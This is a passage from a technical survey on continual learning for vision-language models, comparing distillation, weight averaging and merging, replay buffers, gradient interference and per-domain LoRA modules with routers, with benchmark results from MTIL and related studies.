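Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) introduce MulKI in *Multi-Stage Knowledge Integration of Vision-Language Models for Continual Learning*. The method distils from two teachers using only the new domain's images. It uses the original CLIP to protect zero-shot ability and the previous model to protect the domains already learned, and adjusts the balance between them for each example.

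A third option is to use generated images. *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models* (2025) stores only class names and uses Stable Diffusion to generate images from them. Images generated from earlier domains' class names help the model retain those domains, while images from a varied list of other names stand in for CLIP's private training data. On MTIL's second order, the original CLIP has a Transfer score of 65.4. *Enhancing Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Prefix Weighting* (2026) lists 65.9 for GIFT and 64.2 for ZSCL. GIFT was behind ZSCL only on the satellite dataset, with 51.8% against 55.2%. This is a single result, but a generator trained on ordinary web pictures may well produce poor satellite images, and pathology slides would probably be harder still.

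Distillation on general images can protect skills that a weight penalty does not. Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, trained the image encoder of SigLIP, a contrastive model similar to CLIP, on photographs of products sold online. They then tested it on finding similar food images. A penalty on weight changes did not protect the food results at any strength that still let the model learn. Distillation, which kept the vectors of ImageNet images close to their original positions, left the food results almost unchanged but slowed learning on the products.

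Ypsilantis and colleagues' loss penalises the squared distance between old and new vectors. This kind of loss did poorly in ZSCL's tests, with a Transfer score of 47.6. The difference in results may come from the text encoder. Zheng and colleagues trained both encoders, which can move together without harm, but Ypsilantis and colleagues trained only the image encoder, so its vectors had to stay where the original text encoder could match them.

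### ZSCL's results and later methods

The full ZSCL method also constrains the weights in two ways. It penalizes their squared distance from a reference set of weights, treating every weight alike, and it keeps a running average of the weights, updated at regular intervals during training. The next table shows the results of adding these parts to distillation with web captions.

| Method | Transfer | Avg | Last |
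|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.6 | 55.9 | 77.3 |
| Distillation | 58.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 |
| Distillation and running average | 62.2 | 72.6 | 84.5 |
| Distillation and weight penalty | 67.6 | 74.5 | 83.2 |
| ZSCL (all three) | 68.1 | 75.4 | 83.6 |

ZSCL lost 1.3 points of Transfer, compared with 24.8 for plain fine-tuning, and ended 6.3 points higher on the trained datasets. Distillation recovered 14.3 points of Transfer, and the simple weight penalty recovered another 8.7. With both in place, the running average added half a point.

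These constraints can also stop a model from learning. *Enhanced Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models with Model Fusion* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a version of MTIL with only five training images per class, where ZSCL's Last score was 67.4 and plain fine-tuning's was 67.1. On handwritten digits, ZSCL ended at 58.6%, about where the original CLIP began, while plain fine-tuning reached 93.1%. But the result depends on the order of the tasks. For the second order, *Decomposing and Composing* (2026) reports an Avg of 67.6 for ZSCL and 49.0 for plain fine-tuning.

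Newer methods have overtaken ZSCL on the full benchmark. Gao and colleagues report that MulKI scores 70.1 on Transfer and 85.1 on Last without any reference images, and that their own method, ConDU, scores 70.8 and 87.1. Distillation is still in use. *CREST* (2026) keeps CLIP's own weights frozen but adds a distillation term from the second dataset onwards.

### Averaging the old and new weights

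Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a method called WiSE-FT. The developer fine-tunes as usual and then mixes the original weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_a = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta_1$$

At $a = 0$ this is the original model, and at $a = 1$ it is the fine-tuned one. The result is a single set of weights, so it runs as fast as either model. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five altered versions of the task, including sketches, artworks and objects in unusual settings.

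| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five altered tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average, $a = 0.5$ | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beat both of the models it was made from on both measures. This is fairly simple to explain when training changes only the final linear layer, because the outputs are then a linear function of the weights, and averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two models made different mistakes and that each was more confident on the kind of image it handled better, so the more confident model tended to determine the answer.

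With all layers trained, the argument holds only approximately. If the change $\delta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$ is small, a model's output is close to

$$f(x,\theta_0 + a\delta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + a\,\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)^\top\delta$$

which again moves in a straight line from the old output to the new one. Fine-tuned networks often behave well on this line even when the change is too large for the approximation. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low all the way along the straight path between two sets of weights.

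Shared training history seems to make weight averaging possible. If two networks are trained separately from random starting weights, one may detect stripes with its first hidden unit and circles with its second, while the other does the reverse. Both networks work, but averaging their weights gives two units that each detect a mix of stripes and circles. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the midpoint between independently trained networks often has a very high loss, and that rearranging the units to match can remove most of this increase in loss. A fine-tuned model starts with its units already matched to the original's, but *Task Vector Descent* (2026) cautions that a shared starting point does not guarantee a safe merge.

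Averaging also makes the learning rate less critical. In one comparison by Wortsman and colleagues, two learning rates gave ImageNet scores only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on the altered tests differed by as much as 8 points. A developer could not have chosen between them from the ImageNet scores alone. Averaging removed the trade-off even at the higher rate.

In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues applied the same formula to nine tasks on which CLIP was weak, including satellite images and traffic signs. They chose $a$ for each task on held-out data. Accuracy on these tasks rose by 15 to 60 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. They also found that early stopping, weight penalties and lower learning rates gave trade-offs on the same curve as averaging. They considered averaging mainly more convenient,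 because one training run gives the whole range of trade-offs, whereas each new learning rate requires another run.

### Averaging over a long sequence

Weight averaging alone helps much less when a model trains on many domains in turn. On MTIL, WiSE-FT scored 77.7 on Last and 52.3 on Transfer, recovering less than a third of the zero-shot accuracy that plain fine-tuning lost.

The choice of "old" model creates a difficulty here. Suppose the developer mixes with the original CLIP after every stage, and stage $t$ adds a change $\Delta_t$. The distance from the original, $d_t$, then follows

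$$d_t = a\,(d_{t-1} + \Delta_t)$$

so the first domain's change shrinks by a factor of $a$ at every stage. At $a = 0.5$, less than 0.05% of it remains after 11 domains. If the developer mixes with the previous stage's model instead, the rule becomes $d_t = d_{t-1} + a\Delta_t$. Nothing learned earlier fades in this way, but the changes add up and carry the model ever further from CLIP. Zheng and colleagues tried both and found the previous model the better choice.

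Ilharco and colleagues also averaged the model's weights with those of the previous model, choosing a new $a$ after each of their nine tasks. They scored each model by the average of its accuracy on the new tasks and on ImageNet. For a small CLIP, this score rose by 11 points with averaging and fell by 4.6 without it. Training on all nine tasks together still did better, and for a larger CLIP this joint training came within half a point of using separate specialised models. Averaging nine separately fine-tuned copies did worst.

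### Merging several domains' changes

A set of independently fine-tuned models gives a developer one weight change per domain, $\delta^i = \theta^i - \theta_0$. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed that adding several such changes to the original weights can produce one model that handles all the tasks:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_i \delta^i$$

Problems arise when domains need opposite changes to the same weight. To address this, *TIES-Merging* (2023) discards small changes as noise, picks the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes the same steps. Instead of averaging, Gao and colleagues' method, ConDU, keeps the largest change with the chosen sign and stores enough information to recover an approximation of each separate model.

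The table applies these rules to an invented case with three weights. For simplicity, it skips the step that discards small changes and uses a scale of 1 for TIES.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite change | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Pathology change | −0.20 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Plain average | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| TIES | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| ConDU, merged | +0.60 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
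| ConDU, satellite recovered | +0.54 | +0.36 | 0 |
| ConDU, pathology recovered | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

Plain averaging weakens the changes that both domains need. TIES sets weight 1 to exactly the value satellite needs, but that value is 0.8 away from the one pathology needs, four times as far as the weight's original value was. If pathology depends heavily on weight 1, the merge will damage performance on pathology.

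ConDU avoids this by storing a mask for each domain, with one bit per weight to record whether the domain's change has the same sign as the merged change. To recover the pathology model, it resets weight 1 to its original value, because the signs disagree there. It then multiplies the remaining changes by 1.25, so that their total size matches that of pathology's own changes (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.0, against 0.8 before scaling). Without this scaling, ConDU's final score on MTIL fell from 87.1 to 77.1, and accuracy on flowers dropped from 93.4% to 30.3%.

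For each new domain, ConDU fine-tunes the original CLIP rather than the model from the previous stage. It then recovers all the earlier models, merges them with the new one and updates the masks, which takes about 1% as long as the fine-tuning. If the domain of a test image is unknown, ConDU compares the image with stored average vectors for each class, picks the most similar domains and adds up the outputs of their recovered models.

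| Method | Transfer | Avg | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSCL | 68.1 | 75.4 | 83.6 |
| ConDU, LoRA | 70.3 | 78.3 | 86.2 |
| ConDU, full fine-tuning | 70.8 | 78.8 | 87.1 |
| Separate model per dataset | | | 89.2 |

ConDU's Transfer score is 1.4 points higher than the original CLIP's average of 69.4 on the same datasets. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 5.5 points because they compare the score with CLIP's average over all 11 datasets, 65.3. That average includes the first dataset, aircraft, which Transfer leaves out and on which CLIP is weakest. Some of the 1.4-point gain may come simply from combining several models' outputs.

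When the model isn't told which dataset an image comes from, ConDU's final score drops by only 0.7 points, to 86.4, whereas ZSCL's falls from 83.6 to 77.6. Unlike a single ordinary model, however, ConDU has to choose among specialist models for every unfamiliar image, and a poor choice could undo the benefit.

### Restoring knowledge after fine-tuning

Distillation and weight penalties have to be in place before training starts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, try to repair a model that someone has already fine-tuned. They continue training in search of weights $w$ that have low-loss straight paths to both the original model $w_0$ and the fine-tuned model $w_1$:

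$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(w) + \lambda\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(w_1 + a(w-w_1))\big]$$

The last term measures the new domain's loss at five or ten points on the line between $w_1$ and $w$. A matching term for the original model would need CLIP's private training data, so the method uses squared distance instead. This assumes that the old loss rises equally fast in every direction, and amounts to elastic weight consolidation with all Fisher values equal.

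Wang and colleagues tested MergeTune on 11 datasets by fine-tuning on some of each dataset's classes and testing on the rest. Their main example starts from CoOp, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a few vectors that replace the fixed wording around a class name. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Trained classes | Other classes | Harmonic mean |
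|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoOp, then TIES | 66.95 | 65.71 | 66.32 |
| CoOp, then MergeTune | 80.82 | 73.97 | 77.24 |
| KgCoOp | 80.73 | 73.61 | 77.01 |

MergeTune recovered nearly all the accuracy lost on classes outside the training set and lost less than two points on the trained classes. Merging with TIES made CoOp worse on the combined measure. Wang and colleagues think the original and fine-tuned solutions are too far apart for a direct merge to work.

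The last row suggests that most of the gain comes from keeping the class vectors close to CLIP's. KgCoOp, an older method, does this from the start, and Wang and colleagues note that MergeTune reduces to it when $\beta = 0$. KgCoOp alone already reaches 77.01, so the search for low-loss paths may add little to the distance penalty. Applying MergeTune to KgCoOp raised the score only to 77.98. In practice, MergeTune is probably most useful for models that were fine-tuned without any such protection.

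### Preserving the match between images and texts

MTIL measures classification, but searching for images by caption demands more of both encoders. C-CLIP, by Liu and colleagues, is designed for this kind of matching. After LoRA training on each of its eight captioned image sets, it adds only half of the resulting change to the main weights. This is weight averaging with $a = 0.5$, where the old model is the one from before training on that set.

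C-CLIP also changes the form of distillation, because forcing new vectors to equal old ones hinders learning. It passes each new vector through a small extra network and requires the result to be closer to the same item's old vector than to the old vectors of other items in the batch. This lets the new vectors change as long as they can still be matched to the old ones.

The retrieval columns give the share of queries for which the top result was correct, averaged over the eight datasets after the last stage.

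| Method | ImageNet, zero-shot | Image to caption | Caption to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 67.73 | 8.79 | 20.86 |
| EWC | 40.76 | 27.29 | 26.49 |
| ZSCL | 49.60 | 31.25 | 30.83 |
| LoRA alone | 51.02 | 30.00 | |
| C-CLIP | 60.31 | 40.83 | 37.97 |

C-CLIP learned more and forgot less than the other methods, but it still lost 7.4 points on ImageNet. LoRA alone did about as well as ZSCL, which lost 18 points here compared with 1.3 on MTIL. The setup may explain part of this difference. Liu and colleagues say that earlier methods, including ZSCL, use current data to constrain the model, whereas the original ZSCL uses a separate reference set.

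Combining LoRA with the new loss helped more as the number of datasets grew. Plain fine-tuning on the first two datasets cut ImageNet accuracy to 23.9%, while LoRA alone kept it at 61.5% and the full method at 65.3%. By the eighth dataset, the gap between LoRA alone and the full method had widened from about 4 points to 9.

He and colleagues, who found that similarity scores shift most for images near the boundary between old and new classes, aim distillation at exactly those images. Their method, SeGP-CL, stores no old pictures. It has these steps:

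1. Select images from the new domain that already resemble an old class.
2. Alter their pixels slightly, so that their vectors move towards the old class's text while staying near its average image vector.
3. Record how the model from the previous stage matches these altered images to the old class names, and train the new model to give the same probabilities.
4. Penalise changes in how similar the class texts are to one another, because the text encoder is also in training.

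The altered images only have to lie in the region where new training would do the most damage, whether or not they look like the old class to a person. He et al. report that using them reduced the shift near the boundary across several datasets, while ZSCL and similar methods left it large. Random reference images are spread over the whole space, so distillation on them could easily miss this region.

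### Costs

A teacher takes up memory and computing time. For a model with 7 billion weights, a frozen copy adds 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and every distillation example normally passes through both models. Ypsilantis and colleagues avoid most of this by running the teacher once over the reference images before training and storing its outputs, which works only if the reference set stays fixed. Gao and colleagues found that ConDU took 62% less time than ZSCL.

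ConDU's overhead is mostly storage. The CLIP model in these experiments has about 149 million weights, so one mask takes about 19 megabytes, compared with roughly 600 megabytes for a full copy at four bytes per weight. A mask for a 7-billion-weight model would take about 0.9 gigabytes per domain.

Both methods also require the developer to choose settings. *CREST* has five loss weights. Weight averaging has only one number to set, and Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the domain, but the best value depends on how far fine-tuning moved the model and which skills the developer wants to keep. Ypsilantis and colleagues choose their loss weights with two validation sets, one from the new domain and one of general images, because tuning on the new domain alone would always lead to weaker protection of the old skills. Neither set would reveal damage to a specialised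 skill learned at an earlier stage. A hospital that adds pathology to a model already trained on X-rays would have to keep some X-rays to check for such damage, even if its distillation method needs no old data.

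## Training on several domains together and replaying old data

Developers who still have the old training data can train on all the domains together from the start or replay some old examples during each new stage. Distillation and weight averaging are most useful when that data is no longer available.

### Joint training as a yardstick

Researchers usually judge a sequential method by how close it comes to joint training. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) built a 63-dataset benchmark for contrastive models and treated joint fine-tuning as the upper bound.

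Joint training does not set a strict upper limit on accuracy in each domain. It minimises the average loss over domains, so it can make results slightly worse in one domain in return for a larger gain in another. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, trained a generative model to tell apart closely related categories, such as aircraft models and dog breeds. The model named 69.5% of the aircraft correctly when trained on these data alone, and 66.0% when they mixed in an equal share of general instruction data. On dogs, mixing raised accuracy from 84.4% to 85.3%.

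The result of joint training also depends on how much of each domain's data is in the mixture. *MaD-Mix* (2026) chooses these proportions using a 0.5-billion-parameter LLaVA model and reuses them for a 7-billion-parameter one, which avoids trial runs at full size. When a sequential method beats joint training, the reason may only be that the mixture was badly chosen.

### Interference between gradients

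Two domains interfere when a weight change that improves one makes the other worse. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of their losses at the current weights. A plain gradient step on domain $B$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_B$, which changes the loss on domain $A$ by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_A \approx -\eta\, g_A^\top g_B = -\eta\,\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert\cos\varphi$$

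where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. If the angle is below 90 degrees, the step on $B$ also lowers the loss on $A$. If it is above 90 degrees, the step raises it.

Take an invented model with only two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a satellite gradient of (2, 1).

| Step on | Gradient | Cosine with satellite gradient | Change in own loss | Change in satellite loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
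| Pathology | (1, 2) | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Driving | (−2, 1) | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.3 |

A batch with equal parts satellite and driving data has the average gradient (0, 1). A step along it lowers both losses by only 0.1, because the two domains' gradients for the first weight cancel out. During a driving stage in sequential training, the batches contain no satellite data to counteract the driving gradient, so the satellite loss rises with each step.

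*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) points out that the lengths of the gradients matter as well as the angle between them. If the satellite gradient were a tenth as long, the average would be (−0.9, 0.55). A step along it would raise the satellite loss even though half the examples in the batch were satellite examples.

*Multimodal Instruction Tuning with Conditional Mixture of LoRA* (2024) reports that some pairs of instruction tasks had conflicting gradients, in both shallow and deep layers, while other pairs had gradients that agreed. The angle between two tasks' gradients also partly predicts how an update for one task affects the other. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) describes training one model jointly to interpret and generate images, and the predicted effect of one task's update on the other correlated at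 0.84 with the observed effect.

Some methods try to remove the conflict. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes one from 2020, PCGrad. It finds pairs of gradients with a negative cosine and removes from each the part that opposes the other. In the example, the satellite gradient becomes (0.8, 1.6) and the driving gradient (−0.8, 1.6), so their average is (0, 1.6). A step now lowers both losses by 0.16 instead of 0.1. But (0, 1.6) points the same way as the plain average (0, 1), so a higher learning rate would have had the same effect here. Critics make a similar objection to these methods in general, because ordinary training matched them in large comparisons once the researchers had tuned the weight of each task. *PiKE* (2025) reports that PCGrad did about as well as plain mixing in language-model pre-training, where conflicts were rare, and that it needs extra memory for each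 task's gradient.

### Which tasks help each other

Gradient angles describe single steps, and they change as the weights move. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, measured the effect of whole training runs instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL with LoRA on one of 13 perception tasks at a time and tested it on all of them, using three model sizes and four random seeds. Their score divides the change in accuracy by the room for improvement:

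$$\text{PGF} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

With a ceiling of 95%, a rise from 90% to 93% scores 0.60, while a rise from 40% to 50% scores only 0.18. The score makes tasks of different difficulty comparable, but it magnifies small changes near the ceiling.

Training on semantic correspondence (matching the same part on two objects of one kind) helped other tasks more than average at every model size. Training on functional correspondence (matching points that serve the same purpose on different objects) did more harm than average. The two tasks have similar descriptions, so a developer cannot safely guess from a description which data will help.

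Larger models benefited more. In the 32-billion-weight model, nine of the 13 tasks all helped one another, while the largest such groups in the smaller models had three or four tasks. Harmful transfer showed no consistent trend with size. In a preliminary test on the 7-billion-weight model, Sachdeva and colleagues trained on mixtures of the tasks that had helped a target task most. This worked better than training on the target task itself when the target was solving jigsaw puzzles or locating objects.

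*Learning More May Not Be Better* (2022), an earlier comparison of 12 tasks, reports that training on image retrieval or on finding a described object tended to help other tasks, whereas training on visual question answering tended to hurt them. Both papers compare tasks rather than image domains, so they don't show whether training on satellite images helps or harms performance on pathology images.

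### Order and similarity

Roth and colleagues varied the order in which a CLIP model with 150 million weights learned new concepts over a sequence of updates. In each update, about a third of the examples were new, a third came from earlier updates and a third came from general web data.

The order of the training data usually made little difference to the final model. The best of four orders ended at 55.2% on the trained material and 65.6% on zero-shot tests, and the worst at 53.8% and 64.3%. The intermediate models differed much more. Progress was slowest when successive updates covered similar concepts and best when the order was random. Two orders had a larger effect on the final model. Training on one whole dataset after another lowered final zero-shot accuracy to about 62.8%, compared with 64.4% for random order. Starting with common concepts and ending with rare ones made the model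 forget a disproportionate amount about the common ones.

Training order had a much larger effect on plain fine-tuning in the eight CLIP sequences of *Select and Distill*. Replay probably accounts for much of the difference. With a buffer of earlier examples, the model finishes training on similar data whatever the order, whereas plain fine-tuning finishes on the last dataset alone.

### When earlier training makes a new domain harder

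Interference can also affect the domain being learned. In the five-domain sequence, plain LoRA scored 25.6% on science, about half of a fresh module's score. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to conflict between domains and call it a loss of plasticity. Longer training did not close the gap.

In the earlier stages, plain LoRA scored within a point of the separate modules, reaching 63.3% on pathology and 51.8% on driving. It fell behind only after the driving stage, and the gap continued into finance, where plain LoRA reached 70.4% and the separate module 89.7%. This suggests that the driving stage was the cause, but the model had also been trained on satellite and pathology data by then. Only a run that went directly from driving to science would isolate the effect of driving.

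Replaying old data did not help with this problem. With replay, plain LoRA again scored 25.6% on science right after that stage. A related method, MoELoRA, scored 25.6% without replay and 25.8% with it. The four scores are so close that the runs may share one specific failure, such as always giving the same option letter, rather than slow learning. In the *MCITlib* re-run, plain LoRA still scored 40.9% on science after the finance stage, so the loss is not inevitable.

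### How replay works

Replay keeps a buffer of old examples, each with its image, question and answer, and mixes them into later training. If $\rho$ is the share of old examples in each batch, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{buffer}}(\theta)$$

In the two-weight example, a driving stage with satellite replay has the gradient $(1-\rho)(-2,1)+\rho(2,1)$. The satellite loss stops rising only when the replay share $\rho$ reaches 37.5%. Suppose the share is smaller, and the satellite answers get worse until their gradient has doubled to (4, 2). A share of 23% is then enough to stop the satellite loss from rising further. A small amount of replay therefore allows some forgetting but limits it.

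The simplest way to fill a buffer is at random. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) gives a typical rule for vision-language models extended to produce robot movements. The buffer budget is 20%, divided equally among the tasks so far, so each task keeps fewer recordings as more tasks are added. If every task has 100 recordings, the buffer holds 20 from the first task when that task ends, but only five from each task after four tasks.

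*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes two methods that choose replay data more deliberately. InsCL adjusts the amount of replay to the similarity between tasks and favours varied, informative instructions. HESIT selects examples by their influence on the gradient.

The timing of replay also matters. *FOREVER* (2026) argues against replaying old data at fixed step intervals, because the same number of steps can change a model a little or a lot, depending on learning rate and batch size. *Replay on Demand* (2026) instead measures how far the loss on each old example has risen above the original model's loss, and replays more when the rise is larger.

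Roth and colleagues directly tested the effect of changing the share of old data, with no limit on storage. The table gives changes in percentage points from an even three-way split.

| General web data | New data | Earlier updates | Trained material | Zero-shot tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 34% | 33% | baseline | baseline |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | −14 | −2.5 |
| 5% | 48% | 47% | +2.2 | −0.3 |

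Removing data from earlier updates did far more damage than cutting general data to 5%. The best trade-off came from a mix of 10% new data, 90% data from earlier updates and no general data. This supports replaying data from the domains a developer has already added, though the zero-shot tests may miss some general skills that general web data would protect.

### What replay achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on the five-domain sequence with and without replay. O-LoRA keeps each domain's LoRA update at right angles to the earlier ones, L2P trains short input prefixes and chooses among them, and HiDe-LLaVA treats different layers of the model differently. The figures are final mean accuracies.

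| Method | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 48.28 | 59.38 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 43.90 | 55.73 |
| L2P | 50.59 | 55.02 |
| ModalPrompt | 50.36 | 48.44 |

Replay raised O-LoRA's satellite score from 62.7% to 76.2% and its driving score from 16.9% to 36.5%, but lowered its finance score by two points. ModalPrompt got slightly worse with replay, mostly on science. The paper reports that replay raised plain LoRA's final mean from 28.5% to 36.8%, but the domain scores listed beside the 36.8% average only 29.8%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

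On the ability track, replay improved the final mean by more than two points for only two of six methods and lowered it by about three points for three others. The track's test questions come from different collections than its training data, so replaying training examples may not protect the skills the tests measure.

Small buffers can be enough for narrow tasks. *Neural Succession* (2026) reports on 20 transitions between tasks, with buffers of up to 1,000 examples. Larger buffers reduced forgetting in every transition, and the median buffer needed to meet a 10% forgetting criterion was 100 examples. The first few examples helped most where forgetting without replay was worst, which is consistent with the growing gradient in the two-weight example.

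Pretraining also affects how well a small replay buffer prevents forgetting. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), the pretrained robot model Pi0 had an average forgetting score of 0.12 with a buffer of 100 samples. Three comparison models scored between 0.46 and 0.52.

### Replay without the original images

A developer who cannot keep old images can generate substitutes, as GIFT does for CLIP, but GIFT's weak result on satellite images suggests that this approach may work less well in specialised domains.

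Another option is to keep only the questions from the old data, pair them with images from the new domain, and generate the answers with the previous model. This can preserve the old answer format, which is often lost first. It is less likely to preserve visual knowledge, since a question about cell nuclei makes no sense when paired with a street scene.

A model can also generate all of its own replay data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a text-only model with 2 million weights that learned to add, reverse and sort three-digit inputs and to do modular addition, one task after another. It generated examples of the earlier tasks, and training on them eliminated forgetting without any stored data. These examples looked exactly like the original training data, which is easy to achieve for sums. A generative vision-language model produces only text, so it would still need a source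 of images.

As a compromise, Guo and colleagues mention storing the model's internal vectors instead of the raw examples. This takes less space and exposes less about the people in the data, but the vectors go out of date if later training changes the layers that produced them.

### Mixing general and domain data in one stage

Developers who adapt a model to a single domain can include general data from the start. Yu and colleagues compared this with training on general instructions first and then on fine-grained categories. The mixed run drew equally on both. The last row gives the mean over six sets of categories, including aircraft, birds and food.

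| Test | General data only | General, then domain | Mixed in one stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 65.31 | 48.67 | 65.02 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 27.36 | 13.45 | 26.79 |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 42.43 | 20.36 | 41.11 |
| Maths (MathVista) | 22.60 | 16.70 | 23.20 |
| Fine-grained categories | | 85.76 | 85.44 |

Mixing prevented nearly all the losses in general ability and lowered the score on the new categories by 0.3 points. A lower learning rate in the second stage might also have prevented some of those general losses, as it did for Li and colleagues. They also found that mixing in general instructions protected familiar skills.

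*Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) reports a similar result for a 3-billion-parameter model specialised in visual perception. Adding maths and science data raised its MathVista score by 4.4 points and its score on MMMU's exam questions by 1.7, with no loss in perception.

The losses without general data can be extreme. In the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), a recommendation model trained with general data kept 92.7% accuracy on school maths problems, down from 94.3%. The version trained without it scored 4.7% on those problems and 0.12% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test. Guessing on MMLU would give about 25%, so much of this collapse must come from answers in the wrong form.

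Domain training does not always need this protection. *TARS* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on four collections of animals and insect pests lowered its score on the general benchmark MMBench by at most 2.0 points. However, a single broad benchmark could miss losses like those Yu and colleagues saw on charts and documents.

A single stage can also help within one domain. Developers often train medical and food models first on captioned images and then on questions and instructions. In *On Domain-Adaptive Post-Training for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that a LLaVA model's score on writing recipes fell from 25.3 after the caption stage to 16.2 after the instruction stage. Combining the two kinds of data in one stage gave 24.8 and raised the average over four food tasks from 29.0 to 42.0. Replaying all the captions in the second stage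 achieved only part of that gain, with an average of 36.6.

Single-stage training scored higher in seven of nine comparisons across three models and three data sources. Both exceptions involved the smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on biomedical data, where single-stage training scored 1.2 and 3.8 points lower. Cheng and colleagues tested these models only in their target domains, so they did not measure any loss of general ability.

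### Limits of replay

A replay buffer stores old data, so any rule that requires deleting that data applies to the buffer too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for the stated purpose. Replaying generated images instead reduces the problem but may not remove it, because a generator trained on patients' images can sometimes reproduce them.

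The usual obstacle to replaying pre-training data is that developers can't access it, but they can substitute public data. *CapTrack* (2026), for example, uses about 30,000 public instruction examples as replay data for language models. Roth and colleagues compared substitutes by drawing 2 million examples from each of several web collections. One collection preserved up to 2.4 points more zero-shot accuracy than their standard choice, perhaps because it covered more languages and cultures.

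A buffer also protects rare cases poorly. If a condition appears in one slide in 1,000, a buffer of 100 randomly chosen slides has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it, and a buffer of 1,000 still has a 37% chance. A developer can reserve places for rare conditions, but only for those that someone has already labelled. *Replay on Demand* can also miss rare conditions, because it responds only to forgetting that raises the loss on its stored examples. If the buffer contains no slide with the rare condition, that loss can stay low while the model loses the ability to recognise the condition.

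## Separate modules for each domain and a router to choose between them

Most of the remedies so far train a single set of weights on every domain, so later training can still overwrite what the model learned earlier. A developer can prevent this by freezing the base model and giving each domain its own added weights. With LoRA, the model adds the product $B_kA_k$ to the frozen matrix $W$ for inputs from domain $k$, and training on that domain changes only $B_k$ and $A_k$. After five domains, the satellite module has not changed since the end of the satellite stage and gives the same answers, so accuracy on satellite questions can fall only if the system applies the wrong module. Users seldom state which domain a question belongs to, so a router has to predict it from the image and the words. The router also learns the domains one after another, so it can forget how to recognize earlier ones.

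### MR-LoRA step by step

MR-LoRA is the method that Zhao and colleagues proposed alongside their five-domain benchmark. For each new domain, it works as follows:

1. Train a fresh LoRA module of rank 128 on the domain's data. The base model and all earlier modules stay frozen.
2. Keep 20 pairs of images and questions from the domain, without their answers.
3. Write a short description of the new module and add it to a routing prompt, which lists every module under a letter and asks for the letter of the most suitable one.
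4. Train one extra LoRA module, the router, to give the right letter for all the stored pairs. It makes 40 passes over them at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶.
5. At test time, run the model with the router module to get a letter, then run it again with the chosen domain module to get the answer.

The language model has to process the image and question twice, because different weights are active in each pass. The table gives the results after all five stages.

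| | Satellite | Pathology | Driving | Science | Finance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, accuracy | 32.29 | 28.28 | 15.59 | 35.55 | 62.56 | 34.85 |
| MR-LoRA, accuracy | 79.87 | 62.71 | 51.89 | 52.48 | 89.69 | 67.33 |
| Questions sent to the right module | 97.83 | 95.85 | 96.82 | 91.86 | 100 | 96.47 |

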